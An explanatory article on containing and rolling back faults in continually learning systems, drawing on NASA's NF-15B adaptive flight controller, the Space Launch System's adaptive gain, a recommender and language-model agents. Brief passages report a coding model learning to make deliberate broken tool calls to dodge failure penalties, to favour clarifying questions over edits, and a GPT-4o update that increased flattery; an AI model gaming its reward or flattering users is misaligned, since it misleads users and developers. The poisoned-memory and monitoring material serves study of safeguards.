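# Rolling back continually learning systems without discarding useful adaptation

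## What a continually learning system stores, and how it goes wrong

Continual learning is learning from a stream of experience without retraining from scratch on all the data. With most machine-learning systems, engineers train a model, test it, and run it unchanged until a replacement is ready. A continually learning system keeps changing while people use it, so its behaviour depends on both what its designers built and what it has experienced since. Some flight controllers, recommender systems and language models now work this way.

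Undoing some of what a continually learning system has learned can repair misbehaviour, but it may also remove adjustments that performance or safety has come to depend on, such as a correction for a damaged control surface. A useful adaptation is a learned change that improves behaviour under current conditions, so a change that is useful in March can be harmful by June. How much useful adaptation a repair can save depends on what the system stores and how the fault entered it.

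### Three systems that learn in use

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters in operation to reduce the error it measures. NASA flew one in the 2000s on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter, and Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) describe it in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model converts the movement into the rotation the aircraft should make. The controller then uses an approximate model of the aircraft to calculate which control-surface deflections would produce that rotation. The real motion differs from the reference because the aircraft model is inexact, and damage makes it less accurate. A conventional correction based on the error's size, accumulated total and rate of change compensates for part of the difference.

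A neural network deals with the patterns that recur in the error. It takes a set of signals B, built from sensor readings, control commands and constants, multiplies them by learned weights W, and adds the result to the command. Leaving out a term that restrains the growth of the weights, the learning rule is

dW/dt = −G · Z · B

where G, the adaptation gain, sets the speed of learning and Z is a learning signal computed from the error. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, who flew and engineered the tests, put it more plainly: the network stores the aircraft's measured response and uses it to alter the flight-control gains.

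A recommender learns from clicks rather than from tracking error. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ByteDance built to rank short videos and advertisements. Its parameters are the embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers that represent each user and item, and the weights of a neural network that turns embeddings into predictions. When a user clicks, the system matches the click with a record of what was on offer to make a training example. Training servers adjust the parameters and, every few minutes, send the changed embeddings to the servers that answer users. The network's weights change more slowly, so ByteDance sends them less often. The system needs frequent updates because of concept drift, which means that the patterns in the data change. For example, a user's interests can shift within minutes.

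Language models learn in use by two routes, one of which changes the weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model from users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs a set of tests on the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that also updates an agent's weights during deployment, and keeps the agent's past runs so that training can reuse them.

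The other route leaves the weights alone and changes what the model reads. An agent, meaning a language model that takes actions with software tools, can write down lessons from its work and retrieve them later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) presents agents that learn from deployment feedback this way, and in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) a coding agent revises a written skill after each round of program repairs. One formula, from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, covers both routes:

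(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, s is whatever else persists (memories, skills, stored examples), e is the new experience and U is the update procedure. In the benchmark's main tests θ never changed, and all the learning went into s. An agent can therefore keep learning after an operator locks its weights, if its memory is still open to updates.

### The parts of the learned state

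The learned state is everything a system has changed through experience and will use later. It includes a good deal besides the parameters, though people often think only of those.

| Part of the learned state | Examples | After a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Network weights, embeddings, controller gains | Return as they were at the last save |
| Optimizer variables | Momentum, step sizes, gain matrices | Return only if the save included them |
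| Running statistics | Accumulated error, averages of past inputs | Return only if the save included them |
| Stored examples | Replay buffer, logged interactions | Remain if the system wrote them to disk |
| Memory entries | An agent's notes and skills | Normally remain, since persistence is their purpose |

A restart keeps what the system has written to permanent storage and loses whatever it held only in working memory. ByteDance saves the state of its training servers once a day, so a server that fails can lose a day's learning. Liu and colleagues found the loss of quality tolerable. The NF-15B wrote a chosen set of network signals to permanent memory whenever the network was running, but Larson and colleagues describe that file as material for analysis after the flight. Such a log is not a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the learned state from a known moment.

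The less visible parts matter because they steer the next update. Recursive least squares is a standard estimation method, set out in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), that keeps a gain matrix Γ beside its parameters θ:

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − Γₖ₋₁ φₖ₋₁ (ŷₖ − yₖ)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and φ is the vector of input signals. In the basic method, every informative observation shrinks Γ, so later observations move the estimate less. Restoring θ from two months ago while keeping today's Γ therefore leaves the system with old values that it is slow to change.

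Neural networks have the same problem in other forms. Some continual-learning methods store earlier examples in a replay buffer and train on them again, and some keep a "teacher", a copy of an earlier model whose answers the new one should match. AI Engineer's *Continual learning*, a teaching chapter, points out that restoring earlier weights does not restore the earlier buffer or teacher. Changing which version answers users therefore does not by itself recover a sound basis for further learning. A restart can cause the same mismatch by accident if it loads day-old weights with current memory.

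### How faults enter

Corrupted data is the simplest case. A sensor fails, a log mislabels events, or an attacker plants records, and the system learns from them as it would from any other data. The X-15, an experimental rocket aircraft, had an early "self-adaptive" control system that had worked on previous flights. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, that system contributed to a fatal accident in 1967, which began with an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment. In an agent, the corrupted data may be a sentence. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) covers poisoned, outdated or misattributed records that then alter the agent's answers, tool use and later memory entries.

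Sometimes every record is accurate but the objective is wrong. Cursor used to discard training examples in which its model had made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). The model could therefore avoid the penalty for failing by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and training pushed it towards doing so deliberately. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a better-known case. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update was a conventional release, but the same mechanism applies to continual learning. In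 such a case there is no bad record to find, because the ratings are real.

A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. Recommenders always have one, because users can click only on what they see. Suppose a passing error lowers the score of some category of video. The system shows fewer of those videos and collects fewer clicks on them, so it has less evidence with which to correct the score, even though the original error may be long gone. Cursor had a similar loop. Its reward did not penalise the model for code it had not written, so training favoured clarifying questions over risky edits. Cursor trains each version on interactions with the version then in use, and the reward's incentive never reversed. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if monitoring had not caught the problem.

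Parameter drift is harder to see, and it needs no wrong objective. A controller can learn its correct parameters only if the signals passing through it vary enough to tell the candidates apart. The technical condition is persistent excitation: over every time window of some fixed length T, the signals φ must satisfy

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, for some α > 0

which means that they must carry information in every direction of the parameter space. An aircraft in long, steady flight may not supply it.

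Suppose a system's next output is half its current output plus a control input, and the target output is 1. The controller sets the input to −p × output + q × target, where p and q are learned, so the next output is (0.5 − p) × output + q. The ideal pair is p = 0.5 and q = 1, but any pair with q = p + 0.5, such as (1.4, 1.9), also keeps a steady output at exactly 1. While the output is steady, these pairs cannot be told apart from the data, and small disturbances can push the parameters along the line between them with no visible loss of performance. At p = 1.4, the factor (0.5 − p) is −0.9, so any deviation from the target flips sign at each step and shrinks slowly, but above p = 1.5 deviations grow.

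Control engineers call the result bursting. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* describes how the parameters drift towards the unstable value, the output starts to oscillate, the oscillation makes the parameters readjust, and they settle at a new set of constants. The drift can then start again. An engineer who looks only at the burst will date the fault far too late, and the system may seem to have recovered afterwards.

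Finally, the world may have changed and the system may not have adapted yet. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports a test of this sort, in which engineers abruptly altered the aircraft's stability in flight to imitate a failure or damage. When this happens, the tracking error rises even though nothing has contaminated the learned state, which still fits the aircraft as it was before the change. This case calls for more learning, unlike the other four, which call for less learning or different learning. Yet all five can look alike from outside, because the error rises in each.

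### Why undoing the fault is difficult

There are five main responses. Freezing stops learning but keeps the current learned state in use. A fallback controller is a fixed, separately tested controller that takes over when a pilot or a monitor disengages the learning one. Rollback replaces the current learned state with an earlier checkpoint. Selective unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used the chosen data. State surgery resets, edits or removes one part of the learned state and leaves the rest unchanged.

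Choosing between these is hard because people usually don't notice faults at once. Detection may come days or weeks after onset, the moment the fault first entered the learned state. Meanwhile the system keeps learning from both good and bad data, and both kinds of change go into the same parameters and memory. By the time someone notices the fault, the newest state is contaminated, and the last clean state lacks the useful changes made since onset.

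Engineers also can't simply remove the harmful part of what a system has learned. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, argues that changes to shared weights cannot in general be undone without a saved copy, because the same weights carry many behaviours at once. Storing changes in a separate component that engineers can unload avoids this problem, but only for the changes they put there. Restoring a saved copy reverses everything learned since it was made, including what was useful. OpenAI's return to the previous GPT-4o, which took about a day, gave up whatever was good in the update, and there was less to lose because that model had not been learning continuously in the meantime. Memory written in plain language is easier to inspect but not always easier to judge, because the same entry may help in one place and do harm in another. *Task-Specific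 Agent Memory For Continual Learning* describes how a rule learned from one family of programming errors can carry over through shared memory into work on another.

There is little evidence on how well repairs work, at least for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent memory and state, counts 27 that deal with recovery. None reports how often recovery succeeds after a corruption, how much state it loses, or how much time and computing it takes.

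### A two-number example

In an invented example of this difficulty, a controller's learned state consists of two numbers, (a, b), and its error is the sum of their squared deviations from the correct values. On day 59, engineers save a checkpoint at (1.0, 0.4). These values are correct at the time, so the error is zero.

From day 60 a sensor fault feeds the controller bad readings, which add (0.2, 0.6) to the learned state. On day 65 the world changes, and the correct values become (1.5, 0.4). The controller learns this change and raises *a* by 0.5. On day 75 somebody notices the fault. The system now holds (1.7, 1.0), and its error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40.

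| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, day 59 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Added by the sensor fault, from day 60 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Added by learning the changed world, from day 65 | +0.5 | 0 |
| State held on day 75 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Correct values on day 75 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

On day 75, the engineers have only the checkpoint and the system's current state. They can see that a has risen by 0.7 and b by 0.6, but not that all of the change in b is damage while most of the change in a is worth keeping. The example is also simpler than a real case because its two contributions add together. In a neural network, each update starts from where the last one ended, so a fault on day 60 changes what the system learns from good data on day 65.

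## Stopping the harm: freezing, limits and fallback controllers

In the two-number example, someone notices the fault on day 75, before anyone knows its cause. The system is still learning and acting on what it has learned. Finding the cause may take days, while a bad command can overload an aircraft's structure within seconds, so the first response has to work without a diagnosis. Operators can stop the learning, limit what the learned state can command, or hand control to something that doesn't learn. The NF-15B had all three safeguards, and its engineers described them in enough detail to show the drawbacks of each.

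### What each safeguard does to the learning law

The full learning rule for the NF-15B's network includes a damping term. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give it in this form:

dW/dt = −G · (Z · B + L · |Z| · W)

As before, W is the weights, B the signals they multiply, Z the learning signal computed from the error, and G the adaptation gain. The new constant L sets the strength of the damping.

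The first term, Z · B, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the signal attached to that weight. If a signal is zero when the error occurs, this term does not change that signal's weight. The second term shrinks every weight, and shrinks large weights faster.

Freezing sets dW/dt to zero, which is equivalent to setting G to zero. The weights keep their last values, but the network's output still changes because B does. A frozen network with one bad weight therefore makes a bad correction whenever the matching signal is large. If a broken sensor caused the original problem, its readings still reach the command through B.

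A dead zone is a band within which the controller treats an input as zero. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the NF-15B had dead zones to keep its networks from adapting constantly to small errors, and that engineers chose their widths in simulation. Learning stops while the error is inside the band, which slows the drift that can occur in long, steady flight. But small errors stay uncorrected, including any caused by a fault already in the weights.

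Weight limits keep each weight between a minimum and a maximum. This caps the correction the network can make, whatever it has learned, but it also caps the correction for real damage. Limits are useful even when every sensor works. Bomben and colleagues found that an abrupt but ordinary manoeuvre, such as a full-stick roll, produced brief large errors that pushed the weights towards a high-gain setting, which can make the aircraft oscillate.

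The damping term limits the weights more gently. Suppose a fault holds Z constant at −0.2, with G and B both equal to 1. Without damping, the weight climbs by 0.2 every second, reaches 20 after 100 seconds and keeps growing. With L = 0.1, the damping grows with the weight and would fully cancel the climb at a weight of B/L = 10. The weight is about 8.6 after 100 seconds and never passes 10.

The damping term contains |Z|, so it acts only while there is an error. In calm flight both terms vanish and the weights stay constant. This preserves both useful adaptations and hidden faults until the next error.

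### The floating limiter

The NF-15B's network ran on a single computer with no backup, which fed a flight control system with four redundant channels. Larson and colleagues worried most about a hardover, a command that drives a control surface rapidly in one direction and holds it there. The pilot also required that disengaging the network change the aircraft's acceleration from steady flight by no more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

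The engineers first tried an envelope monitor, which returned control to the conventional control laws if the angle of attack, rotation rates, accelerations or certain other quantities left a permitted range. In a simulated pitch-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft already had so much momentum that the acceleration peaked at about 10.5 g. An envelope monitor can react too late because it measures the aircraft's motion, which lags behind the command that causes it. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, though Larson and colleagues judged that response unacceptable too.

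The floating limiter that they added checks the command itself. It keeps a window around the network's command, and inside the window the command can change as fast as the actuators can move. The window re-centres itself on the command, but only up to a fixed speed, the drift rate. In the version by Napolitano and colleagues, with s for the command, w for the distance from the centre to the edge, R for the drift rate and h for the length of a time step, the edges at step n are:

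upper(n) = min[ s(n) + w, upper(n−1) + R·h ]

lower(n) = max[ s(n) − w, lower(n−1) − R·h ]

Quick corrections in alternating directions stay inside the window. A slow change, such as re-trimming a lopsided aircraft, moves the window with it. A fast change in one direction reaches the window's edge.

When the command reaches the edge, the limiter keeps it from growing faster than the drift rate and signals the network to stop learning. It also starts a counter. If the command stays at the edge for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the flight computers disengage the network and return to the conventional laws. Stopping the learning at once makes sense because the aircraft is no longer receiving the command that the network computes. If learning continued, the network would be learning from error caused partly by the limiter.

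A command that grew slowly enough would never reach the edge, so the limiter also has a fixed outer range. A command that leaves this range triggers immediate disengagement.

In the pitch settings, for example, the network commands an angular acceleration in degrees per second squared. Before any failure, the window's edge is 52 from its centre and the drift rate is 1 per second. If the command jumps from 0 to 200, only 52 gets through, and when the network disengages a tenth of a second later, the edge has moved to 52.1. The outer range, set at 300, would not have caught this jump.

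When a control surface fails, however, the network does need to issue large new commands. The engineers loosened the limiter for a three-second transition after each simulated failure, then changed it again once the aircraft had settled. One pitch setting raised the drift rate to 50 per second during the transition and 90 afterwards. At 50 per second, a runaway command still grows by only 5 in the tenth of a second before disengagement.

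Larson and colleagues simulated hardovers with and without the limiter. Two of the tests in the table also included a simulated failure of either the canards (small movable surfaces ahead of the wing) or a stabilator (one half of the movable tail).

| Simulated hardover | Peak vertical acceleration without the limiter | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch-up command | About 10.5 g | About 2.3 g |
| With the canard response reversed and halved | 11 g | About 2.5 g |
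| With the left stabilator locked | 8.5 g | About 2.5 g |

In the canard case, loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit without the limiter and stayed below 80% with it. The engineers inserted a hardover at every half-second of each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs.

The limiter also disengaged the network when nothing was wrong. In a few simulations it did so within moments of engagement or partway through a manoeuvre, typically with the largest simulated failures, where adaptation has the most to correct. Replacing the scripted stick movements with recordings of a human pilot solved the problem, because the pilot compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. Bomben and colleagues report no nuisance disengagements in flight with normal piloting and a few with aggressive flying. The pilots also had to limit how fast they pulled the stick back, because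 pulling it faster than the window could drift risked a disengagement.

Monitoring more signals may allow faster detection with fewer false alarms, but it also makes the monitor harder to validate. Napolitano and colleagues started with 36 signals, covering tracking errors and the network's weights and outputs, and found none of them redundant. In one simulated failure, the network's output revealed the problem but the sum of its weights did not. In another, only the sum of the weights revealed it. The team still cut the list to six to keep the monitor simple enough to validate. Tighter settings could recover some of the lost speed but would cause more false alarms.

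### A fallback needs room to recover

The NF-15B follows a general pattern called the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. The architecture has a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple fallback controller that engineers have tested thoroughly, and a rule for switching between them. The rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of conditions from which the fallback can bring the system back without breaking a safety limit. The complex controller may do anything that keeps the system inside that region.

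Suppose a learning controller drives a car towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes v²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, so the car is recoverable if the obstacle is at least 40 metres away. But the monitor checks only every half-second, and in that time the learning controller might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The car would cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second, from which braking takes 44.1 metres. The monitor must therefore switch if the gap is less than 54.35 metres. A monitor that waited for 40 metres could switch too late, like one that waits for 6 g.

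In a full Simplex design, engineers calculate the recoverable region and prove that the fallback keeps the system inside it. The NF-15B team relied on simulated hardovers and flight tests instead. These are weaker evidence than a proof because they cover only the conditions the team tried, but an aircraft with a failed control surface is hard to model in a way that permits a proof.

Napolitano and colleagues designed switching rules for the project that made the experimental controller harder to start than to stop. Their monitor sorted warning signs into nine categories and gave each a green, yellow or red flag. A pilot could engage the experimental controller only if all the relevant flags were green. Once it was running, a yellow flag blocked any new simulated failure or removed one already present, and a red flag automatically returned the aircraft to the conventional control laws.

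Some of these flags depended on bounds calculated from a signal's recent average and spread. Such bounds adjust to different flight conditions, but a slow fault can shift the average and therefore the bounds. The team therefore added fixed limits to its simplified monitor.

A fallback can also be too weak for the situation the learned state is handling. Bomben and colleagues ruled out testing larger stabilator failures because an unexpected return to the baseline aircraft would have been too violent, so the fallback limited how much adaptation they could safely test. In the scheme by Napolitano and colleagues, returning to the conventional control laws also switched off the simulated failure, so the fallback took over a healthy aircraft. With real damage, the conventional laws would have to control an aircraft that was still damaged.

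### Why switching jolts the system

Two controllers given the same sensor readings usually compute different commands. If the learning controller is holding a control surface at 6 degrees and the fallback's command is 2 degrees, an instant switch moves the surface 4 degrees as fast as the actuator allows. The switch can be worse if the fallback, like many conventional controllers, adds up past error to remove steady offsets. If that sum kept growing while the fallback was not in control, its first command may be far off.

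Engineers can smooth the handover by setting the fallback's accumulated term so that its first command equals the last command before the switch. The command then moves away from that starting point as the fallback responds to new errors. They can also blend the two controllers:

command = (1 − λ) × learned command + λ × fallback command

with λ rising from 0 to 1 over some chosen period. Over two seconds, the 4-degree jump becomes a movement of 2 degrees per second.

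Both methods assume that the last learned command was reasonable. After a hardover it isn't, and blending would keep applying part of the runaway command for two more seconds. A limiter in front of the switch helps because it keeps the last command close to earlier, sensible ones.

The NF-15B pilots tested the jolt by disengaging the system in the middle of 3 g turns, half-stick rolls and 3 g rolling reversals. Bomben and colleagues describe all the transients as benign. Loads in these clearance flights were mostly below 70% of the design limit, with a few readings of up to 84% on the ailerons. Even so, in case the system disengaged unexpectedly during the formation-flying tests, the pilots stayed two aircraft-widths from the other plane, which was further than usual.

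### A gain that returns to normal

Another way to limit learning is to let it fade, as NASA's Space Launch System does. This rocket launched Artemis I in 2022 and, as Dinner (2026) reports in *New videos of NASA's Artemis II launch show the absolute power*, Artemis II in April 2026. Its main controller uses settings that engineers calculate before launch. An adaptive component multiplies that controller's output by a gain, k, with a separate k for each axis of rotation. At k = 1, the main controller works as designed.

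Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, set out the original law. They write k as a fixed minimum of 0.5 plus an adaptive part kₐ, which changes as follows:

dkₐ/dt = (1 − kₐ/k_max) · a · e² − α · kₐ · y − β · (k − 1)

The first term raises the gain when the rocket's motion differs from a reference model by an error e, and falls to zero as kₐ nears its maximum of 1.5. The second lowers the gain when y, a measure of rapid oscillation in the steering command, indicates that the controller may be exciting the rocket's structure or its sloshing fuel. The constants a and α set the strength of the two terms. Together the limits keep k between 0.5 and 2.

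The last term returns the gain to normal. If e and y are both zero, only −β(k − 1) remains, and k moves towards 1 from either side. With the β of 0.05 that Orr and VanZwieten used in simulation, the deviation shrinks by about 63% every 20 seconds. A gain of 1.5 falls to about 1.18 after 20 seconds and 1.02 after a minute.

The law that flew on Artemis I looks different. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, give it as

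k = H{ limit( Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ + 1 ) }

where yₑ measures the error, yₛ the oscillation, the constants K their influence, and H is a filter that smooths the result over time. There is no separate term for the return, but the constant 1 does the same work. When both signals are zero, the input to the filter is 1, and the output settles at 1. If H is a simple first-order filter with cutoff frequency c, and k is within its limits, the law becomes

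(1/c) · dk/dt = Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ − (k − 1)

which has the same restoring term as the original.

The last equation also shows that the gain stays at 1.3 only while the error and oscillation signals supply a net 0.3. Once they stop, the adjustment fades, even if the condition that called for it remains. The flight version also filters out constant errors, so a steady offset can't hold the gain up indefinitely. The NF-15B's damping, by contrast, stops when the error reaches zero, which leaves the learned weights in place. Losing the adjustment quickly is acceptable for a rocket that climbs for a few minutes, but a damaged aircraft may need the same correction until it lands.

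Before the adaptive gain flew on the rocket, Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues tested it on a fighter jet, as described in *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*. They deliberately made the controller excite a real vibration in the airframe, at about 9.5 cycles per second, and the adaptive gain suppressed it. On Artemis I, VanZwieten and colleagues found that the gain stayed within 10% of 1, except in yaw around booster burnout, when engineers expected more activity. The flight showed that the adaptation did no harm on a normal ascent, but there was little for it to correct. The designers also kept the option of turning the adaptation off, which is simple because the fallback is the main controller with the gain k set to 1.

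### When freezing fails

Freezing prevents new damage but does not repair existing damage. In the two-number example, freezing on day 75 fixes the state at (1.7, 1.0), so the error stays at 0.40.

Freezing earlier isn't always better. Suppose the sensor fault had done all its damage by day 64 and the engineers had frozen the system then, at (1.2, 1.0). When the correct values changed to (1.5, 0.4) on day 65, the error would have become 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, because the frozen system would have kept all the damage and missed the useful adaptation. The error can also grow after a freeze if the correct values keep changing. If the system is frozen on day 75 and the correct value of a then rises to 2.2, the error grows from 0.40 to 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61.

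One of the rocket simulations by Orr and VanZwieten shows the same difficulty on a scale of seconds. They lowered the frequency of the rocket's main bending vibration by 30% and made the sensors more sensitive to it, which destabilised the ordinary controller. The adaptive gain dropped almost to 0.5 soon after it switched on, then climbed back towards 1 as the vibration's frequency rose during the flight. Freezing the gain at its lowest point would have left the rocket with about half its intended steering response for the rest of the ascent.

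Freezing can even make a stable system unstable. Larson and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that the NF-15B's tracking error and weights stay bounded, but such proofs usually depend on the weights continuing to change. Take a system whose deviation x from its target grows by itself, with a controller that pushes back in proportion to a learned weight W:

dx/dt = (1 − W) · x

dW/dt = x²

The system is stable only if W is greater than 1, but the controller doesn't need to know that. While x is not zero, W keeps rising, and eventually it passes 1 and x dies away. The proof uses the quantity V = ½x² + ½(W − 2)², which measures both the deviation and the distance of the weight from a safe value, 2. Its rate of change is

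dV/dt = (1 − W)x² + (W − 2)x² = −x²

so V never increases, and neither x nor W can grow without limit. The second part of the sum comes entirely from the learning.

Suppose the deviation x starts at 1 and W starts at 0. By the time W reaches 0.8, x has grown to 1.4. If learning continues, x peaks at about 1.41 and then falls to zero. If an operator freezes W at 0.8, x keeps growing at a rate of 20% of its current size per second and exceeds 10 after ten seconds. The proof is correct, but it assumes that learning continues, so it does not apply to the frozen system.

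Using freezing as a safe response therefore requires testing the values at which the system might freeze. VanZwieten and colleagues describe how engineers checked the rocket's stability with the gain fixed at different values between its limits, and separately checked whether variations within those limits could destabilise it. This is practical with one gain per axis, but a neural network has far too many combinations of weights to test this way, which is a good reason to keep a fallback available as well.

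### Freezing weights and memory separately

A language-model agent can learn through both its weights and its memory. Different processes usually update the two, so freezing the agent requires stopping both.

| | Memory accepts new entries | Memory is read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues | Weights and memory both change | New weights can still change behaviour |
| Training stops | The agent still learns through its notes and skills | The learned state is fixed, but the agent still uses it |

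The main tests in *Continual Learning Exam* fall in the lower left cell, so locking the weights would have stopped nothing there.

When a model learns from its own use, as Cursor's does, pausing weight updates doesn't stop suspect training data from building up. A faulty version that stays in service keeps producing interactions that reflect the fault, and these accumulate in any system that logs them. The same problem arises in a service like CLaaS, which reuses an agent's past runs. Operators can keep recording during a freeze, since the records may help to find the cause, but they need to store the records where the training process can't use them automatically.

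Making memory read-only prevents only one of the harms covered in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, the spread of bad records into later memory entries. The agent can still retrieve a poisoned note and act on it, much as the NF-15B's frozen network would still apply a bad weight. To stop that, the operator has to block the suspect entries from retrieval, or turn off the whole memory if nobody knows which entries are bad. Turning it off also takes away every useful lesson the agent has stored.

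A write ban can also disrupt work in progress. An agent that can't record which steps of a long task it has finished may repeat them, which matters if a step sends a payment or deletes a file. A temporary store for each task avoids this, provided the system discards it when the task ends without copying its contents into permanent memory.

The closest equivalent to a fallback controller is an earlier model with its learned memory turned off and its permissions reduced. Operators need to test that combination in advance, because an older model may not work properly with current memory or tools. They also need to decide beforehand what will trigger the switch. OpenAI needed about a day to return to the previous GPT-4o, but the NF-15B could disengage its network in a quarter of a second because the conventional control laws were already on board and the switch did not require a human decision.

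## What an aircraft loses when its in-flight learning is reset

After operators contain a fault, their decision about what to do with the learned state depends on how much the system has come to rely on it. NASA's tests with the NF-15B give an unusually direct estimate of that reliance. Pilots flew the aircraft with simulated failures, first with the neural network off and then with it on, and engineers measured how close the aircraft was to losing control in each configuration.

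### Gain margin and phase margin

A flight controller repeatedly measures the aircraft's motion, compares it with the intended motion and moves the control surfaces. Two numbers describe how far this loop is from instability.

Gain margin is how far the loop gain, or strength of the correction, can change before control is lost. Too strong a correction overshoots, and too weak a correction can't hold an aircraft that tends to diverge on its own. The failure discussed here weakened the loop, so the relevant margin is how much further the gain could fall. In the small system from the previous section, control was lost if the weight W fell below 1, so a W of 1.22 could fall by 18% and a W of 1.78 by 44%. Engineers express gain margins in decibels (dB), where m dB means a factor of 10^(m/20), so these margins are 1.7 dB and 5.0 dB.

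Phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where the returning correction is as large as the original disturbance. Lag matters because a correction that arrives half a cycle (180 degrees) late adds to an oscillation that it should oppose. A common design rule is a gain margin of at least 6 dB and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees.

### What the network was worth

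The NF-15B's canards normally move with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. To make the aircraft less stable, engineers multiplied this movement by a number called the canard multiplier. At 1 the canards move normally, at 0 they don't respond to the angle of attack, and at −1.5 they move 1.5 times as far as normal in the opposite direction.

In the tests Bosworth reports, the pilot first flew a series of stick taps, rolls and turns of up to 4 g, which produced errors for the network to learn from. The pilot then performed a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed. Bosworth calculated the margins from the aircraft's response to the sweep and a mathematical model of the controller.

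| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, network off | Gain margin, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB | Not flown | 12.4° | Not flown |

At −0.5, the network made little difference to either margin. At −1.5, it raised the phase margin from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees and the tolerable drop in loop gain from 18% to 44%. Depending on the damage, learning therefore provided anywhere from almost none to most of the aircraft's stability margin.

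Phase margin somewhat overstates the benefit. Dividing it (in radians) by the frequency at which it applies gives the extra delay, in seconds, that the loop can tolerate. At −1.5, the loop can tolerate 0.15 seconds without the network and 0.21 with it. This is a smaller improvement than the one in phase margin, because the adapted loop acts faster and a given delay reduces its phase margin more. At −0.5 and −1.0, the adapted aircraft could tolerate slightly less delay than the unadapted one, about 0.2 seconds compared with 0.24.

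These figures compare two configurations that pilots flew separately. Nobody erased the weights in mid-flight, so the tests did not measure the transition. After a real erasure, the network would start learning again unless someone had turned it off. The unadapted figures are best read as an estimate of the aircraft's stability until the network relearned.

### Why more learning was not always better

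The weight on the current pitch error changed in proportion to the size of the failure, as the engineers wanted. Other weights kept changing, especially after the larger failures. The weight on angle of attack shrank when the pilot pushed the nose down after a turn and grew during the frequency sweep, so its value depended partly on the latest manoeuvre.

At a multiplier of −1.5, the pilot flew a second sweep without resetting the weights. The weight on the pitch command reached its limit of −0.5, and the loop gain kept rising. A higher gain helps when a failure has weakened the loop, but it reduces the margin at high frequencies, where a strong correction can shake the aircraft's structure. Bosworth found that the high-frequency margin had fallen and that a resonance was forming at about 15 radians per second (2.4 cycles per second).

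The cause was an unavoidable error. No aircraft can keep up with the stick in the fast part of a sweep, but the learning rule adjusts the weights for the resulting error as it would for any other. Pilots don't fly sweeps in normal service, though Bosworth notes that a gust or an abrupt turn to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

The aircraft followed its reference model more closely in the second sweep, which was an improvement by the network's own measure. But the network did not measure stability margin, so it could respond to a shrinking margin only once oscillations began. A falling tracking error is therefore not enough to show that learning should continue.

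### What the pilots felt

Margins describe the loop without a pilot in it. In the 2006 flights, two pilots also rated the aircraft on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Scores up to about 3 are Level 1, or satisfactory, 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3. A second scale, from 1 to 6, rates pilot-induced oscillation (PIO), in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it oscillating. The pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and also tracked an aircraft through a 3 g turn. Each task had one part for moving onto the target and another, called fine tracking, for staying on it.

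With the canard multiplier at −0.5, turning the network on improved Pilot A's PIO rating in formation from 4 to 1, which matched the rating for the undamaged aircraft. Pilot B's fine-tracking score improved from 4 to 2, but the score for moving into position worsened from 3 to 4. The margins had hardly differed at this setting, so they evidently don't measure something that pilots notice.

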